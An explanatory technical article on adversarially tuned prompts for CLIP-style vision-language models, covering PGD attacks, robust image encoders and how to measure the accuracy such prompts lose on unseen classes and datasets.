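# How adversarially tuned prompts for vision-language models lose accuracy on unseen tasks, and how to measure it

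## What an adversarially tuned prompt is and what it can lose

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with a short text, or prompt, for each possible class. A person can write these prompts ("a photo of a dog"), or a training procedure can learn a substitute for the wording from a few labelled images. An adversarially tuned prompt is learned from images with small, deliberate changes meant to make the model err. It usually helps the model withstand similar changes, at least on the classes seen in training. Training leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it takes little compute. However, a prompt learned on one set of classes and then frozen may do worse on other classes than the handwritten prompt it replaced.

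### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which they trained at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a string of words into a vector of the same length. During training the model received batches of 32,768 pairs and had to work out which text belonged to which image. Each update raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the false ones. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles.)

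Classification reuses this matching. The user writes one text per class, the text encoder turns each into a vector, and the image goes to the class whose vector is most similar to its own. To get probabilities, CLIP divides each similarity by a number called the temperature and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the results and scales them to sum to one:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(f(x),w_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(f(x),w_j)/\tau)}$$

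Here $f(x)$ is the image's vector, $w_j$ the text vector of class $j$, $K$ the number of classes and $\tau$ the temperature.

Suppose there are two classes, and a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 to "a photo of a cat". At $\tau = 0.01$ the scaled scores are 28 and 24, and the probability of "dog" is $e^{28}/(e^{28}+e^{24}) = 1/(1+e^{-4})$, about 98%. A gap of 0.04 between two rather low similarities is enough for a confident prediction.

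The value 0.01 is realistic. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature along with the weights but capped the factor by which it multiplies the scores at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives CLIP's score as 100 times the cosine. Some papers omit $\tau$ from the formula for brevity, including Li, Guan and colleagues' *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. Code that followed the shortened formula would give the dog a probability of 51%. The winning class would be the same, but the training loss and the usual attacks use these probabilities, so the omission matters to anyone who re-implements them.

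The text vectors need to be computed only once per set of classes, and they then act as the weights of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder. A new prompt therefore changes the classifier's weights but not the image's vector.

### Replacing the words with learned vectors

The wording of a prompt affects accuracy, partly because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the label alone. Adding "a type of pet" helped on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where "boxer" could otherwise mean an athlete. Templates like these are called hand-crafted prompts.

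Finding a good one by trial and error is slow, and the results are touchy. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, gained more than five points just by putting "a" before the class name. They proposed to learn the context instead, with a method called CoOp (Context Optimization). It exploits the fact that the text encoder does not work on words directly. The encoder first looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each word or word fragment, and nothing requires the vectors that go into it to match real words. CoOp puts $M$ free vectors, the context vectors, where the words of the template stood, and keeps the name of the class at the end:

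$$t_i = (v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_i)$$

where $c_i$ holds the ordinary word vectors for the name of class $i$. The training procedure compares the model's predictions with the right labels, passes the error back through the frozen text encoder and adjusts $v_1$ to $v_M$. Nothing else changes. Four context vectors amount to 2,048 adjustable numbers, in a model that has about 150 million, by the count of Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*.

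The learned vectors do not read as language. In *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to the vectors they had trained on pet photographs and found "stores", "sun", "amore", "favorites" and "ama". Nobody can tell where such a prompt will work by inspecting it, so the only way to find out is to test it.

All classes share the same context vectors, so any new class name can still be added to the end of the prompt. To use a prompt trained on "cathedral" and "arrival gate" for "wind farm", we look up the word vectors for the new name, append them to the context vectors and run the text encoder, just as we would with the hand-written template. A fixed prompt is one that stays the same for every input after training.

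Some designs can't be applied to new classes. One variant of CoOp learns separate context vectors for each class, so it has none for a class it wasn't trained on. Similarly, a linear layer on top of the image encoder has one row of weights per training class and can't produce a row for another. Li and colleagues leave both out of their tests on other datasets for that reason. A shared prompt always yields an answer for an unseen class, but the answer may be poor because the context vectors were trained only in combination with the class names in the training set.

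### Attacked images and training against them

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, although a person would notice no difference. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) first defines the set of changes that the attacker may make. In work on prompts, this set usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values normally come in 256 levels, which software rescales to run from 0 to 1, so the two common settings, ε = 1/255 and ε = 4/255, let each value move by up to one level and up to four levels respectively.

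An attack can succeed by changing CLIP's similarities only slightly. If the altered dog picture has a similarity of 0.25 to the dog text and 0.27 to the cat text, the model assigns "cat" a probability of 88%.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, searches for such a change step by step. It starts from a random point inside the budget. It then computes how the loss, a measure of the model's error on the true class, responds to each pixel value, moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original:

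$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ stands for the clipping. PGD may miss the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that more searching of the same kind would barely increase the loss. This is encouraging for prompts but may not carry over to them, because the images came from MNIST and CIFAR10, datasets of very small images, and the networks were much simpler than CLIP.

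Adversarial training makes the attack part of the learning. For a prompt with context vectors $v$, the aim is

$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;v)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the change $\delta$ to each image that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses $v$ to keep the average loss on the changed images low. Mądry and colleagues minimise over all the weights of a network, whereas prompt tuning minimises over $v$ alone. Training typically alternates between attacking a batch of images and adjusting $v$ to lower the loss on them, though some methods save time by attacking the images once in advance. Because $L$ depends on the prompt, the attack does too, and an image that fools the model with one prompt may not fool it with another.

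A prompt offers limited protection because the attack moves the image's vector, while the prompt can only rearrange the text vectors around it. Li and colleagues report that prompt tuning could not effectively protect a CLIP model with ordinary weights. They therefore start from a robust encoder, which is a CLIP image encoder whose own weights were adversarially trained, and most later work does the same. Theirs was trained with a method called TeCoA. Zhang and colleagues report large gains on ordinary CLIP, but they assume the attacker knows nothing about the tuned prompt.

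Papers report two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Tables often label them "Acc." and "Rob.", or "Nat Acc" and "Adv Acc" as in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024). The gap can be very large. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP with hand-crafted prompts correctly classified 66.1% of 1,000 clean ImageNet images, but only 6.6% after 40 steps of PGD with an unusually large perturbation budget of 16/255.

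Robust accuracy can be interpreted only alongside the perturbation budget used to measure it. Using hand-crafted prompts on a robust encoder, Li and colleagues report an average robust accuracy over eleven datasets of 32.1% at 1/255 and 10.3% at 4/255. Clean accuracy also differed, at 45.2% and 33.0%, probably because each budget had its own encoder weights, since the budget itself does not affect unaltered images. Clean accuracies reported "for TeCoA" in two papers may therefore come from different models.

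### Three kinds of unseen task

A task can differ from a prompt's training data in its class names, its images or both, and the 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues includes a test for each case.

In the base-to-new test, the experimenter splits the classes of one dataset in half, trains the prompt on one half (the base classes) and tests it on the other (the new classes). With SUN397, a dataset of scene images, the prompt might be trained on cathedrals and arrival gates and tested on wind farms and railways. The type of image and the kind of question stay the same, and only the classes and their names change.

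A cross-dataset test takes a prompt tuned on one dataset, usually ImageNet with all its classes, and tests it on others that may show textures, aircraft models or satellite views of land. Some of these tasks are much less familiar than others. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so it overlaps with a dataset of pets, but it has little in common with satellite images.

Another test keeps the classes but changes the style of the images, such as by evaluating a prompt tuned on ImageNet photographs on sketches of the same objects. This doesn't show whether the context vectors work with new class names, so a prompt can do well on it and still fail on new classes.

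In each case, "unseen" means unseen during prompt training. CLIP's 400 million training pairs very probably include most of these subjects. According to Li and colleagues, their robust encoder was also trained on the entire ImageNet training set, with hand-crafted prompts. That training included the "new" half of ImageNet's classes and used the same template that serves as the comparison, so results on those classes may not be typical of the other datasets.

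### Transfer loss

To say that a prompt loses something, one needs a reference point, and the obvious one is the hand-crafted prompt that it replaced. Transfer loss is the difference between the two on an unseen task, with the same image encoder:

$$\text{transfer loss}=A_{\text{hand-crafted}}-A_{\text{tuned}}$$

$A$ is accuracy in per cent, so the loss is in percentage points, and a positive value means the tuned prompt does worse. Clean and robust accuracy each need their own calculation. For robust accuracy, both prompts have to face the same attack budget and number of attack steps, and the attack has to be run afresh against each one. A single combined number would hide the fact that the two losses can have opposite signs. When Li and colleagues moved a prompt from ImageNet to the satellite dataset EuroSAT, the clean loss was 3.4 points and the robust loss was −2.0 points, a small gain.

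Many papers instead report the drop in accuracy from base to new classes, which is different from the transfer loss. In Zhou and colleagues' results, averaged over eleven datasets, CoOp prompts learned from clean images scored 82.69% on the base classes and 63.22% on the new ones, a drop of 19.47 points. Hand-crafted prompts scored 69.34% and 74.22%, so CoOp's transfer loss on the new classes was 11.00 points. The rest of the drop is the 13.35 points that CoOp gained on the base classes, minus 4.88 points because the new classes happened to be easier. A prompt that learns its base classes very well will therefore show a large drop even if it loses no accuracy on the new classes compared with hand-crafted prompts.

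### What papers mean by "generalisation"

Names for these tests differ from paper to paper. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the word "generalization" in the names of three of their four tests. One of these is cross-dataset generalisation, which Li and colleagues call "zero-shot" performance.

| What the test uses | Zhou and colleagues, 2022 | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
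|---|---|---|---|
| Training classes, fresh images | – | in-distribution performance | few-shot classification |
| New classes, same dataset | base-to-new generalization | – | base-to-new generalization |
| Other datasets | cross-dataset transfer | zero-shot performance | cross-dataset generalization |
| Same classes, changed images | domain generalization | out-of-distribution generalization | domain generalization |

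"Zero-shot" has several meanings. Radford and colleagues note that in computer vision it usually refers to unseen categories, but they use it for unseen datasets. In papers on prompts, "zero-shot CLIP" often means CLIP with a hand-crafted prompt and no further training.

A more serious confusion arises when "generalisation" is used for results that involve no unseen task. Zhang and colleagues report that their adversarially tuned prompt is more robust than a CoOp prompt, "albeit at a slight cost to generalization". They train and test each prompt on the same dataset, so "generalization" here means clean accuracy on that dataset's test images rather than accuracy on unseen tasks. The drop is also relative to another learned prompt. Compared with hand-crafted prompts, on the smaller of their two models, the same method raised clean accuracy on seven of eight datasets, including from 71.4% to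 87.6% on the flowers dataset. None of these results measure accuracy on classes outside the training set. *A Similarity Paradigm Through Textual Regularization Without Forgetting* (2025) avoids the confusion by calling tests on the training classes "non-generalization few-shot learning".

Chen and colleagues describe another kind of loss, which they call "robust generalization overfitting". They tracked an adversarially tuned prompt as it trained on Caltech101 at a budget of 4/255. Its error on attacked images held steady for the base classes but rose for new classes. The gap between attacked and clean error also widened, but only for new classes. This compares the prompt with its own earlier state, so it doesn't show whether the prompt is better or worse than the hand-crafted one. A prompt that deteriorates in this way can still outperform the hand-crafted prompt at the end of training,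 and one that holds steady can underperform it throughout.

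## How the prompts are trained, and which choices tie them to the training task

All the training procedures fit a small set of vectors, the prompt, to attacked images while CLIP's weights stay frozen. They differ in when they generate the attacks and where they insert the vectors, and both choices affect how much protection the prompt gives. How closely the prompt is tied to the training task depends mostly on simpler settings, such as the number of classes and the length of training.

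The names AdvPT (Zhang and colleagues' method) and APT (Li and colleagues' method) are easy to confuse because both abbreviate "adversarial prompt tuning".

### Attacking the images once

AdvPT takes advantage of the frozen image encoder. Zhang and colleagues run ten steps of PGD on every training image, at a budget of 8/255, and attack only the image encoder. The attack pushes the altered image's vector as far as possible from the original's. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which normally compares two probability distributions. Since the calculation uses no text, the attack doesn't depend on the prompt and doesn't need to be repeated when the prompt changes.

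The procedure stores the vectors of the attacked images in a table called the adversarial embedding bank, after which it no longer needs the image encoder. Each update draws a batch of stored vectors, runs the current prompts through the text encoder, computes the similarity of each stored vector to each class, and adjusts 32 context vectors to raise the probability of the right class. Training lasts 100 epochs (passes through the training images), or five on ImageNet.

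This saves a lot of computation. On the pets dataset, AdvPT took less than a tenth of the time needed for adversarial training of the model's weights, even including the time to generate the attacked images. The drawback is that AdvPT trains the prompt on one fixed set of attacked images, which aren't updated to target the prompt as it changes.

### Attacking the current prompt at every update

APT makes new attacks throughout training. One update, in the version that Li and colleagues use by default, goes as follows:

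1. Put the current context vectors in front of the class names.
2. Attack a batch of 32 images with three steps of PGD against this prompt, each step moving every pixel value by 2ε/3.
3. Adjust the context vectors slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images.

Three steps of 2ε/3 add up to 2ε, just enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Chen and colleagues still used three steps of this size in 2026.

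The published pseudo-code for the attack swaps the minimum and maximum in its clipping lines. The line meant to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 instead sets them all to 0, so an implementation that copies it will produce a black image.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the prompt that the training attack targets. The "constant" strategy always attacks "a photo of a [class]". Because neither that prompt nor the encoder changes, the attacked images can be stored and reused, much as in AdvPT. The "on-the-fly" strategy is the one described above. The "perturbed" strategy also shifts the prompt's own word vectors during the attack, in whatever direction raises the loss further, which adds passes through the text encoder. Their results, averaged over eleven datasets at 4/255 with 16 shots and 16 shared context vectors, were:

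| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training (hand-crafted prompt) | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| Constant | 44.4 | 12.3 |
| On-the-fly | 51.1 | 20.2 |
| Perturbed, largest shift of the prompt | 53.3 | 18.0 |
| Perturbed, smallest shift of the prompt | 51.6 | 20.3 |

The constant strategy yields more than half of the clean gain but only about a fifth of the robust gain. It trains the prompt on images made to fool the old template, but the test attack targets the new prompt. The perturbed strategy adds no robustness and loses some when the shift is large, probably because images made to fool a shifted prompt are less likely to fool the real one.

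### Prompts in both encoders

Another family of methods puts learned vectors into the image encoder too. CLIP's image encoder is often a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. These methods can insert learned vectors alongside the patch vectors at the input and again at later layers. The learned vectors affect the encoder's final vector for the image, so unlike a text prompt, they can change how far an attack moves that vector.

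*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* compares several designs of this kind:

- AdvVP learns on the image side only. It has five vectors and a border of adjustable pixels, 30 wide, around the picture, and it keeps the hand-crafted text.
- AdvVLP learns two vectors per layer in each encoder, in the first nine layers, and trains the two sides independently.
- AdvMaPLe has the same layout, but computes the image-side vectors from the text-side ones with a learned linear map, so the two sides move together.

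The paper's own method, FAP, reverses the direction of that map and uses a different training objective. It has about 420,000 trainable parameters, roughly fifty times as many as an APT prompt with 16 shared vectors. Training takes ten epochs in most tests, and the attack takes two steps at 1/255.

The number of layers with prompts seems to matter more than the number of vectors per layer. Inserting prompts in twelve layers instead of two raised FAP's robust accuracy from 19.0% to 57.3% on one dataset, while using twelve vectors per layer instead of two raised it from 56.9% to 61.8%. The caption gives the dataset as StanfordCars, but this is probably wrong, because the paper's main results for StanfordCars are 54.2% clean and 19.2% robust. These accuracies are much closer to its results for the flowers dataset.

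These designs can also fail in training. On Food101, with 16 shots, AdvVLP's clean accuracy averaged 43.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 29.9 points. Two runs near 64% and one near 1% would give those figures, and random guessing among 101 classes would be about 1% accurate. The paper examines a similar failure on DTD, a dataset of textures, where the loss stopped falling soon after training began. Tuning the prompt on clean images beforehand fixed the problem. A failed run will also score badly on unseen classes, so evaluations should check accuracy on the training classes over several runs before attributing a low score to poor transfer.

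### Why APT starts from a robust encoder

When Li and colleagues tried APT on an image encoder with ordinary weights, robust accuracy was no higher than with the hand-crafted prompt, and training sometimes collapsed. They attribute this to the prompt having far fewer trainable parameters than the encoders. Another reason is probably that a text prompt can't limit how far an attack moves the image's vector, whereas a robust encoder does.

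Results from two papers can be compared fairly closely. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* trains a text-only prompt, AdvTP, with 16 context vectors for 200 epochs. This is nearly the APT recipe, but applied to ordinary CLIP. Both papers use the same eleven datasets and the same size of image encoder. The figures below are for a budget of 1/255, and the tuned prompts use 16 shots. The last two rows come from Li and colleagues.

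| Image encoder | Prompt | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hand-crafted | 61.9 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary | Text only (AdvTP) | 60.7 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary | Both encoders (AdvVLP) | 58.6 | 30.8 |
| Ordinary | Both encoders (AdvMaPLe) | 64.2 | 33.0 |
| Robust | Hand-crafted | 45.2 | 32.1 |
| Robust | Text only (APT) | 66.5 | 49.0 |

A tuned text prompt adds about 2 points of robust accuracy on the ordinary encoder and about 17 on the robust one. This supports Li and colleagues' finding, but only for text prompts. Prompts in both encoders bring ordinary CLIP to about 31–33%, roughly the level of the robust encoder with hand-crafted text. An image prompt alone is not enough, since AdvVP averaged 14.3% and its clean accuracy fell to about 1% on three of the datasets.

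AdvPT, an apparent counterexample, shows large gains from tuning the text side of ordinary CLIP, but its attacker doesn't know the tuned prompt. On the smaller of their two models, Zhang and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 13 to 33 points on each of eight datasets, at a test budget of 16/255. Like the training attack, the main test attack pushes the image's vector away from where it started without using any text, so the prompt is tested on the kind of shift it was fitted to. Li and colleagues' constant strategy, which also trains on attacks that ignore the new prompt, kept little of its robust gain against an attacker who knew that prompt. AdvPT would probably lose much of its gain against such an attacker too, although Li and colleagues did not test it.

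### What tuning gains on the training task

People accept the risk of poor transfer because the gains on the training task are large. Li and colleagues tested a shared context with 16 shots, a robust encoder and a perturbation bound of 4/255. It raised average clean accuracy over eleven datasets from 33.0% to 51.1% and robust accuracy from 10.3% to 20.2%. These tests use new images of the same classes, so they don't measure transfer.

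The gains vary widely around these averages. Accuracy improves greatly on flowers and satellite images, while ImageNet gains only 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the small ImageNet gains to the encoder, which had already been trained on all of ImageNet with the hand-crafted prompt.

Much of the improvement comes from fitting the prompt to the dataset and has little to do with attacks. Li and colleagues also tuned prompts on clean images, again with the robust encoder, and report the difference for each dataset. On average across the datasets, training on attacked images raises robust accuracy by 6.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with tuning on clean images. A prompt tuned on clean images would then have about 55% clean accuracy and 13% robust accuracy. Tuning on clean images therefore accounts for all of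 the clean gain over the hand-crafted prompt and about 3 of the 10 points of robust gain.

If only the training classes are needed, a prompt isn't clearly the best choice. With 16 images per class, an adversarially trained linear layer on the same encoder reached 51.5% clean and 22.9% robust accuracy, slightly ahead of the shared prompt on both. The prompt does better with very little data. With one image per class, it scored 33.1% clean and 11.4% robust, against 19.2% and 8.5% for the linear layer. The prompt's other advantage is that it accepts new class names, which is useful only if it classifies them well.

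Chen and colleagues trained APT prompts on half the classes of each dataset, using 16 images per class and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Compared with the hand-crafted prompt, the trained prompts raised average robust accuracy by 12.8 points on those classes but lowered it by 5.2 points on the other half.

### What ties a prompt to its training classes

The softmax in the training loss runs over the training classes only, so a change to the context vectors that helps tell those classes apart lowers the loss, whatever it does to the text vectors of other class names. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) describes the same problem in tuning on clean images, where training on class labels alone may pull the text vectors away from the meanings that CLIP had encoded. One reason it gives is that a bare class name carries little meaning.

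**Shots and classes.** Training on more images per class reliably improves accuracy on the training task. For a shared context at 4/255, Li and colleagues report that clean accuracy rises from 33.1% with one shot to 54.9% with all the training data (100 shots for ImageNet), and robust accuracy rises from 11.4% to 24.8%. But extra images of the same classes add no new class names, so they probably do little to help the context vectors work with other names. Training on more classes might help with that.

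Training on 16 shots can mean very different amounts of data, because shots are counted per class and datasets differ in their number of classes. EuroSAT has ten classes, so 16 shots give 160 images, and a base-to-new test leaves five classes and 80 images for training. Sixteen context vectors of 512 numbers have 8,192 parameters in total, about a hundred for each of those 80 images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 16 shots give 16,000 images, about two for every parameter.

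**Length of training.** At 16 shots, Li and colleagues train for 50 epochs on ImageNet and 200 on every other dataset. On EuroSAT, that means 1,000 updates, using each of the 160 images 200 times with a fresh attack each time. They report the final prompt and don't stop early. Not stopping early may be harmless on the training classes, but Chen and colleagues' curves for Caltech101, described earlier, show the error on attacked images of new classes rising as training goes on. Methods that put prompts in both encoders usually train for only ten epochs. If they transfer better than APT, the shorter training is one possible reason, along with their design.

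**Number of vectors.** A single shared vector achieves most of the gain. In the tests of Li and colleagues at 4/255 with 16 shots, one vector reached 43.6% clean accuracy and 16.8% robust accuracy. Four vectors reached 48.1% and 18.6%, and sixteen reached 51.1% and 20.2%. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that its own method was less sensitive to length. On DTD at 1/255, both accuracies stayed within about 3 points for lengths from two to eight vectors. Both experiments measure accuracy on the training task, so they don't show whether a longer prompt transfers worse. That is plausible, because a longer prompt has more freedom to fit the training classes.

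Prompt length also differs between tests within one paper. Li and colleagues use 16 vectors for their main results on the training task, but a single vector, tuned with 100 shots, for their tests on other datasets. They did not measure transfer for the 16-vector prompt that produced the large gains, so their results do not show that one prompt achieves both those gains and the reported transfer.

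The context vectors can be shared by all classes or learned separately for each class. With class-specific context, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of classes. Sixteen vectors per class come to 81,920 parameters for EuroSAT and about 8.2 million for ImageNet.

The extra freedom pays only when there is enough data. The table shows how far each kind of context moved average accuracy from that of the hand-crafted prompt, in points of clean/robust accuracy, in the tests of Li and colleagues at 4/255:

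| Context | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +0.1/+1.1 | +8.8/+4.9 | +18.1/+9.9 | +21.9/+14.5 |
| Class-specific | −4.9/−2.2 | +8.9/+4.1 | +21.2/+10.4 | +26.4/+16.7 |

When trained with one shot, the class-specific context does worse than the hand-crafted prompt even on the classes it was trained on, but with all the data it does better than both the hand-crafted prompt and the shared context. It can't be used on new classes, so its transfer loss is undefined and its scores don't show how the shared context would do on those classes.

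## Choosing what to compare the tuned prompt with

When a paper says that adversarial prompt tuning costs a model some of its "zero-shot generalisation", the size of the loss depends on the baseline. Some authors compare the tuned prompt with original CLIP, some with a hand-crafted prompt on a robust encoder, and some with a prompt tuned on clean images. The answers differ a lot, because the tuned model differs from each baseline in a different number of ways. Four set-ups are enough to separate the causes:

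| Set-up | Image encoder | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original CLIP | Hand-crafted |
| 2 | Robust | Hand-crafted |
| 3 | Robust | Tuned on clean images |
| 4 | Robust | Tuned on attacked images |

If $A_1$ to $A_4$ are their accuracies on the same unseen task, then

$$A_1-A_4=\underbrace{(A_1-A_2)}_{\text{encoder cost}}+\underbrace{(A_2-A_3)}_{\text{tuning cost}}+\underbrace{(A_3-A_4)}_{\text{attack-training cost}}$$

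The encoder cost is the accuracy that a hand-crafted prompt loses when the image encoder is hardened against attacks. The tuning cost is the accuracy lost by fitting a prompt to a few classes, with or without attacks, and the attack-training cost is the further loss from training on attacked images. Transfer loss, as defined earlier, is $A_2-A_4$, so it leaves out the encoder cost. Any of these terms can be negative. The encoder cost nearly always is for robust accuracy, because hardening the encoder is meant to raise robust accuracy.

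The sum is exact, but the value of each term is specific to the encoder it was measured on. Tuning might lower accuracy by 11 points on original CLIP and by a different amount on a robust encoder, so we can't use a figure from one in the sum for the other.

### What the robust encoder costs

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the most common way of making a robust encoder, in 2022. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, write out its loss, which is the cross-entropy of each attacked image against the texts of the training classes. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the objective comes to

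$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is CLIP's usual softmax probability and $\theta$ is the weights of the image encoder. The text vectors come from a hand-crafted template and stay fixed. APT uses an objective of the same form, but it tunes the text prompt and keeps $\theta$ fixed.

In the earlier example, the attacked dog picture had a similarity of 0.25 to the dog text and 0.27 to the cat text. These similarities gave "dog" a probability of 12%, and so a loss of $-\ln 0.12$, about 2.1. If training the encoder swaps the two similarities, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

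The TeCoA loss uses only the texts of the training classes, usually the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Cui and colleagues point out that if training shifts an image's vector by $\Delta r$, its similarity to text $i$ changes relative to text $j$ by $(s_i-s_j)^\top\Delta r$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two text vectors. The loss penalises shifts that confuse one ImageNet class with another, but it may barely change when a shift blurs the difference between "ramen" and "pho", two classes in Food101.

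Most later methods add something that pulls the new encoder back towards the original:

- PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds a term that matches the new model's predictions on attacked images to those of the frozen original.
- FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels or texts. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image the vector that original CLIP gave the clean one.
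- QT-AFT, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), combines vector matching of this kind with detailed image captions.
- AGFT (2026), an earlier method by Cui, Guan and Zhang with another colleague, replaces the hard labels with softened predictions from original CLIP.
- TRAG, the new method of Cui and colleagues, penalises shifts of the image's vector most heavily in the directions in which the text encoder's output moves when its input changes slightly.

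Cui and colleagues trained CLIP encoders on ImageNet with each method at 2/255 and tested them on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The averages below leave out ImageNet, which their published averages include.

| Encoder training | Clean accuracy (%) | Encoder cost (points) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 65.9 | – | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 48.8 | 17 | 26.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 53.6 | 12 | 32.0 |
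| FARE | 57.1 | 9 | 29.7 |
| QT-AFT | 56.1 | 10 | 30.2 |
| AGFT | 56.1 | 10 | 33.7 |
| TRAG | 58.8 | 7 | 34.7 |

Hardening the encoder thus lowers clean accuracy by 7 to 17 points before any prompt tuning. Two of the 15 datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, show ImageNet classes in other styles, but excluding them only changes the drop for TeCoA from 17.1 to 17.4 points.

The loss in accuracy varies far more between datasets. TeCoA lost 6 points on ImageNet itself and 7 on STL10, which has ten everyday classes, but 33 on Stanford Cars and 42 on Food101. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, every method in the table lost more than 20 points. If a tuned prompt does badly on food or satellite images, most of the loss may well come from the encoder.

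Training the encoder with a larger perturbation budget also lowers its clean accuracy more. Averaged over all 16 datasets, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by about 9 points at 1/255 and 28 at 4/255. TRAG lowered it by about 2 and 11 points, but these averages somewhat understate the loss on the other datasets because they include ImageNet, its training set, where TRAG raised accuracy from 61.9% to 71.2% at 2/255.

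Even at a single budget, how much accuracy TeCoA loses depends on the training recipe. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, the original recipe was ten epochs with two attack steps per update, and later work got better results from two epochs with ten attack steps and a different optimiser. *Robust CLIP* reports that its own TeCoA encoder clearly outperformed the original on ImageNet and unseen datasets. Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten epochs, so the method may not have to lose as much as 17 points. Differences in the recipe could also explain why FARE was more robust than TeCoA in their tests but slightly less robust in *Robust CLIP*.

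Only part of the accuracy lost by fine-tuning the encoder comes from training on attacks. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clean images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, accuracy rose on TinyImageNet and fell on the other datasets. Training on attacked images moved the weights further from their starting point and reduced clean accuracy substantially. Like an adversarially tuned prompt, an adversarially tuned encoder therefore loses some accuracy from training on a narrow set of classes and some from training on attacks.

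Wang and colleagues report that PMG-AFT beat the best earlier method by 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 5.0 points in robust accuracy, averaged over 15 unseen datasets. When Cui and colleagues tested it with full ImageNet as the training set, its clean accuracy was only about 5 points higher than TeCoA's. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training attack instead. Its attack pushes each image away from an average of many descriptions of its class, while TeCoA's uses a single template. This raised robust accuracy by at least 3.85 points over earlier methods, and clean accuracy was the second highest among the methods compared.

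Tuning a text prompt on original CLIP would avoid the drawback of a modified encoder but adds little robustness. *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that text-only prompts have near-zero robust accuracy on many datasets against AutoAttack, a set of attacks stronger than plain PGD.

### Original CLIP as the baseline

The cross-dataset results in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* are easy to misread as a measure of poor transfer. The paper tunes prompts on 16 images per ImageNet class with a perturbation budget of 1/255, then tests them on ImageNet and ten other datasets. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, and the column for the ten unseen datasets is calculated from the paper's individual results.

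| Method | ImageNet | Ten unseen datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, hand-crafted prompt | 62.1 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| AdvVP | 44.9 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| AdvVLP | 53.2 | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| AdvMaPLe | 52.9 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| FAP | 52.5 | 47.3 | 47.8 |

The three methods with learned vectors in both encoders lose about 14 points on the unseen datasets. The paper correctly concludes that robust adaptation lowers natural accuracy compared with original CLIP. However, the same prompts also lose 9 to 10 points on ImageNet, and poor transfer can't explain that loss because they were trained on every ImageNet class.

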